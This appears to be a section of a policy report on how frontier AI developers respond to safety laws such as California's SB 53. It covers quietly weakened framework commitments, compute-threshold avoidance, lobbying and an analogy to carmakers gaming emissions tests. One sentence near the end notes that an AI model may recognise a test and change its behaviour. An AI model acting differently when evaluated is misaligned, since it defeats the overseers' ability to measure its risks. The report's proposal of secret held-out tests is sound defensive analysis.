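Most large developers had a safety framework before SB 53 required one, so the clearest sign of the law's influence is new documents written to fit it. Anthropic issued a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before the law took effect, and its language on revisions matches the statute almost word for word. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315 and more than a month before the governor signed it. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* describes that framework as designed to match the laws of California, New York and Illinois. The laws almost certainly caused these two cases, which are the best examples of full compliance, but both are changes to paperwork.

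Reviewers have mostly approved of the approach. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can, because it holds developers to their safety commitments. Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step, but say California must strengthen outside assessment and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The Carnegie report discloses that several of its contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the outcome, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives incident reports.

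A developer that writes its own framework can also leave itself room to interpret it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI rejected this reading but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it released with the model. A regulator will find it hard to prove a breach if a company can wait until it releases a model to clarify what its framework requires.

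The best measurements of minimal compliance concern revisions to safety frameworks. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every available public version of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments from one version to the next. For each change in what a commitment required, Zhu checked whether a reader could learn from the developer's own account of the revision alone that this commitment had changed, and in which direction.

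Developers' announcements did not disclose 64% of such changes. In roughly half of these cases the announcement mentioned the general type of commitment without saying what had changed, and in the rest it gave no hint of the change. For example, Google DeepMind defined a dangerous level of AI research ability as a substantial acceleration of progress, "e.g. 2x" the rate of 2020 to 2024. A later version dropped the number and compared progress with "historical rates". The announcement said that DeepMind had sharpened its definitions.

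Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. Someone relying on the developers' own accounts of the changes would have missed 70% of that group, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. Zhu draws no conclusion about intent, and the people who write these accounts may simply be most interested in what is new.

SB 53 requires developers to explain important changes, but the explanation need not list what changed, so a general one satisfies the law. Zhu found no improvement after the law took effect. Readers would have missed 60% of changes in the three revisions completed before January 2026 and 67% in the five completed since. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law had no effect. Zhu, the study's only human author, used Anthropic's Claude models to help classify the changes, and nobody else has checked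 the classifications by hand. The study identifies a simple remedy, which is to require a marked-up copy of the old text. Anthropic publishes these for most of its revisions, though not for its largest.

California has started to rely on more than the companies' own promises. It sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, alleging a public nuisance and unfair business practices (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Two days after the suit, the governor's panel recommended that the state itself set minimum standards for all AI companies (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026).

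### When a company withdraws its own rule

Developers also revise rules they have imposed on themselves. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in 2023, committed the company to pausing development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, removed that commitment. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

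Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while the others went on, the least careful would set the pace of development and the world might be less safe. Critics took the change as evidence that a company will keep a voluntary limit only until doing so puts it at a disadvantage. The newsletter Transformer titled its article *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

Zhu counted 86 changes in the revision. Anthropic added 26 commitments and changed 60 existing ones, of which 56 became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document, and 4 became stronger. Anthropic explained at length why it was loosening promises that bound it alone, but it did not mention 27 of the 86 changes at all. One of these removed a commitment to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards.

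Both readings fit what happened, since a company under competitive pressure would drop the pledge whether or not its argument was sincere. The readings differ on whether Anthropic would accept the same limit if it bound everyone. Its later conduct supports its own account a little. In June it proposed letting the government block a model that failed its tests, and in September Amodei called for common standards. These proposals are weak evidence, though, because proposing a law is much easier than obeying one.

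The pledge was voluntary, so its removal was not caused by a law. SB 53 could still discourage such pledges, because it legally requires companies to do what they write in their frameworks. If that effect were strong, frameworks should have weakened faster once the law was in force. In Zhu's data, 78% of changes weakened a commitment before January 2026 and 72% did afterwards, which doesn't support this concern, though the data again cover few revisions.

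A voluntary limit can bind a developer. Fortune (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI said its unreleased model Astra might have reached the most serious level in its own framework for cybersecurity, and that it paused some internal work until it had better controls. The Hugging Face attack had happened a month earlier, so public pressure may have mattered as much as the framework.

The White House accord of September 2026 adds an outside check. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* lists four promises: internal controls, a team to run them, an external auditor, and a board committee to oversee the work. Companies may choose any auditor. Because the promises are public, the Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish a company that breaks one, even though the accord is voluntary. That risk also gives companies a reason to word their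 promises loosely, as SB 53 does.

### Compute thresholds and ordinary progress

Nobody has yet documented a developer shrinking a training run to stay under a legal threshold. The most suggestive case is OpenAI's GPT-5, which was more capable than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, the research group Epoch AI (2025) estimated that GPT-5 probably took less computing power to train. Epoch AI attributes this to OpenAI's finding that it could gain more, and sooner, by giving a smaller model extra training in reasoning than by building a larger one.

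The timing also makes avoidance unlikely. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, no American law in force used the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. President Trump had revoked Biden's order in January, and California's governor did not sign SB 53 until late September. The EU's threshold was ten times lower, and both models probably exceeded it. A regulator that ranked the two models by training compute would have ranked them wrongly even if no one was gaming the rules. Epoch AI expected the pattern to reverse once OpenAI scaled up the new method, so compute may again rise with ability for a time.

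Steady progress can also weaken a threshold while seeming to tighten it. Mondaq reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 FLOP today, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A regulator that counted these models would see its coverage growing every year. Now suppose that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. After three years, an ability that once took 10^26 FLOP would take

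10^26/3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10^24

which is below even the EU's threshold. A model just under the American line would by then be as capable as one that would originally have needed 27 times the threshold. The rule would cover more models and also exempt more dangerous ones.

Under SB 53, a developer that has trained one model above the compute threshold and earns more than $500 million a year must publish a framework, whatever it builds next. But it must publish a report only on new models that are themselves above the threshold, so it could release a capable model trained with less compute without reporting on it. Rules based on a company's spending would avoid much of this problem.

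### Delayed and withheld releases

The clearest case of a government keeping a model off the market is the June 2026 export-control order, which came three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, not only for foreign nationals, presumably because it could not check each user's nationality in time. The order clearly caused the shutdown, but an instruction to one named company shows little about how developers respond to a general rule that they must interpret themselves.

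Meta's conduct in Europe comes closer to a strategic response. In July 2024 it said it would not release its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because the regulatory environment there was too unpredictable. Its dispute with European regulators at the time was mainly about using people's posts as training data, which falls under privacy law. Only Meta knows whether it would otherwise have released the models. The announcement put pressure on regulators by giving European firms that wanted the models a new reason to complain about the rules.

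### Changing the rule

Of developers' responses to regulation, attempts to influence the rules are the least likely to appear in regulators' data, because they may succeed before a rule exists. OpenAI increased its spending on lobbying Congress sevenfold in 2024 and hired lobbyists for the first time to oppose AI bills in California, according to KPBS's *California is investigating OpenAI’s conversion to a for-profit company* (2025).

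SB 1047 was one of that year's bills. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the governor's veto to objections from the technology industry, and notes that SB 53 later left out SB 1047's requirement for outside audits. In his veto message, the governor instead objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost, which might give the public a false sense of security. His objection may have been sincere, since compute thresholds do have weaknesses. But SB 53 kept a compute threshold and dropped the audits, so the final law matched the industry's wishes more closely than the governor's stated objection.

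Developers were friendlier to SB 53. The law firm Mintz (2025) says the leading laboratories did not publicly oppose it and some supported it, though Broadband Breakfast mentions concerns from OpenAI and similar companies. In 2026 OpenAI endorsed Illinois's SB 315, which does require yearly independent audits, and called it one of the strongest frontier safety laws in the country.

This change has at least two possible explanations. OpenAI may have become more worried about its own models. It may also gain from strict rules, since a company that already has safeguards loses little if the law requires its rivals to add them. In August it said its tighter security had taken "substantial engineering work", according to Fortune. State laws can also serve as a model for federal law. The Great American AI Act would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, and OpenAI wants Congress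 to replace them with a federal framework. Khan notes that OpenAI published its own proposal for that framework the same week Altman met congressional leaders.

Michael Hiltzik's Los Angeles Times column *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) argues that AI companies welcome regulation as long as they have designed it, and quotes Altman's preference for a "lighter touch regulatory stance". Their support for a law is therefore poor evidence of whether it is weak or strong. Comparing drafts is more useful. The sharpest known change was to the June 2026 federal executive order, an early version of which reportedly gave the government 90 days to review models before release. According to AI Central's *Free to Build* (2026), the White House shelved that version in May after lobbying by Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. The final order asked developers to provide early access voluntarily,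 for up to 30 days.

If that report is right, two executives achieved more in a few weeks than a developer could in years of gaming tests. But the timing does not prove that lobbying was decisive, because the administration already disliked binding rules.

### Cars that improved in the laboratory

With so little data on AI, the best guide to the size of strategic responses comes from the car industry. In December 2007 the European Commission proposed a limit on the carbon dioxide emissions of new cars, and the EU adopted it in 2009. Each manufacturer's fleet had to average about 130 grams per kilometre, with a higher allowance for heavier cars. The limit applied to part of the fleet from 2012 and to all of it from 2015, with fines for excess emissions. Officials judged each model by its result in a standard laboratory test.

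A manufacturer could meet the limit by pricing its cars so that customers bought cleaner ones, making cars smaller or less powerful, fitting better technology, or preparing cars to do well in the test. In *Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation*, Mathias Reynaert (2021) studied which of these manufacturers chose, using data on the European car market from 1998 to 2011. If a new car has a lower rating than an older one of the same size, weight and power, neither a shift in sales nor smaller cars can explain the difference. Reynaert found that manufacturers lowered their ratings by 14% through better technology and gaming the test.

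Ratings alone cannot show whether a car is more efficient or only better prepared for the test. In *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, Reynaert and James Sallee (2021) therefore compared the official ratings with fuel use on the road. They used a Dutch fuel-card company's records of how much fuel roughly a quarter of a million drivers bought and how far they drove. The gap between official and actual fuel use increased sharply after governments tightened their policies, which at the time included taxes tied to the ratings as well as the EU limit.

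The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, gathered similar records from several countries. Its report *From Laboratory to Road* (2016) found that cars emitted on average 9% more on the road than in the test in 2001, and 42% more in 2015. Over the same period, the average rating of new cars fell from about 170 to about 120 grams.

| | 2001 | 2015 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
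| Laboratory rating (grams per km) | 170 | 120 | 29% |
| Emissions on the road (grams per km) | 185 | 170 | 8% |

Only 15 of the 50 grams of apparent improvement, or 30%, therefore occurred in real driving. Much of the gap came from preparing cars for the test with methods that the rules did not clearly forbid. Some of it had causes other than gaming. For example, the laboratory test ran with the air conditioning off, and more cars now had air conditioning. Volkswagen's diesel scandal, in which illegal software hid emissions of other pollutants, was a separate matter.

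Reynaert then used an economic model of the market and found that, because of gaming, the policy missed its emissions target and did not make society better off. He blames European politics for the policy's design and weak enforcement. Reynaert and Sallee found that car buyers benefited from gaming overall, even though the climate did not. Gaming is cheaper than better engines, and competition led carmakers to pass on much of the saving in lower prices. Buyers gained more from this than they lost by choosing cars on false information. Regulators should therefore not expect customers to expose gaming.

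Several lessons carry over to AI. Manufacturers began to respond well before the limit applied to them. They made real improvements and gamed the test at the same time, so asking whether firms "comply" or "game" is too simple. The understatement (b in the earlier formula) grew as more money came to depend on the rating. The EU introduced a more realistic test only in 2017, eight years after it adopted the limit, and has since required new cars to carry meters that record their fuel use.

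The same measurement would not work for AI. Fuel use is a single quantity that every driver pays for and can read off a pump, but nobody can directly measure the risk of a catastrophe. The researchers could also average over many thousands of cars, while only a handful of companies release frontier models. And an AI model may recognise a test and change its behaviour without anyone having planned it, which a car does not do. These differences make gaming harder to detect in AI, so the 30% figure is a warning about how large the problem can get, not an estimate for AI.

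### What a regulator could measure

The nearest AI equivalent of the fuel-card records would be a secret test. An independent body could write two sets of questions on the same danger, publish one, keep the other secret, and run both on every new model. Suppose that after a rule attaches penalties to the published test, models refuse 95% of its dangerous requests instead of 80%, but refusals on the secret test rise only from 78% to 83%. Then about a third of the apparent gain is real. If the two scores rise by similar amounts, developers are responding by making safer models. The secret set would need new questions each year, because developers can record whatever evaluators ask their models.

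Regulators could check whether developers are avoiding a compute threshold by looking for bunching, as economists do to detect tax avoidance. If the threshold has no influence, the number of training runs should change smoothly across it. A cluster of runs just below 10^26 FLOP and a gap just above would show that developers are designing around the rule. Developers rarely publish their compute figures, so officials would have to collect them in confidence. A handful of models is too few for this test, but the 200 expected by 2030 might be enough.

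If a disclosure law required developers to list every change to their commitments, researchers could repeat Zhu's count before and after it took effect, which would make the effect of disclosure laws easier to judge. Outsiders could see which company requests had changed the text of a rule if governments published early drafts along with each company's comments.

Most of this work has to start before the next rule takes effect. Reynaert and Sallee needed years of earlier fuel records from Dutch drivers to show that the gap between official and on-road fuel consumption widened after the policy changed.
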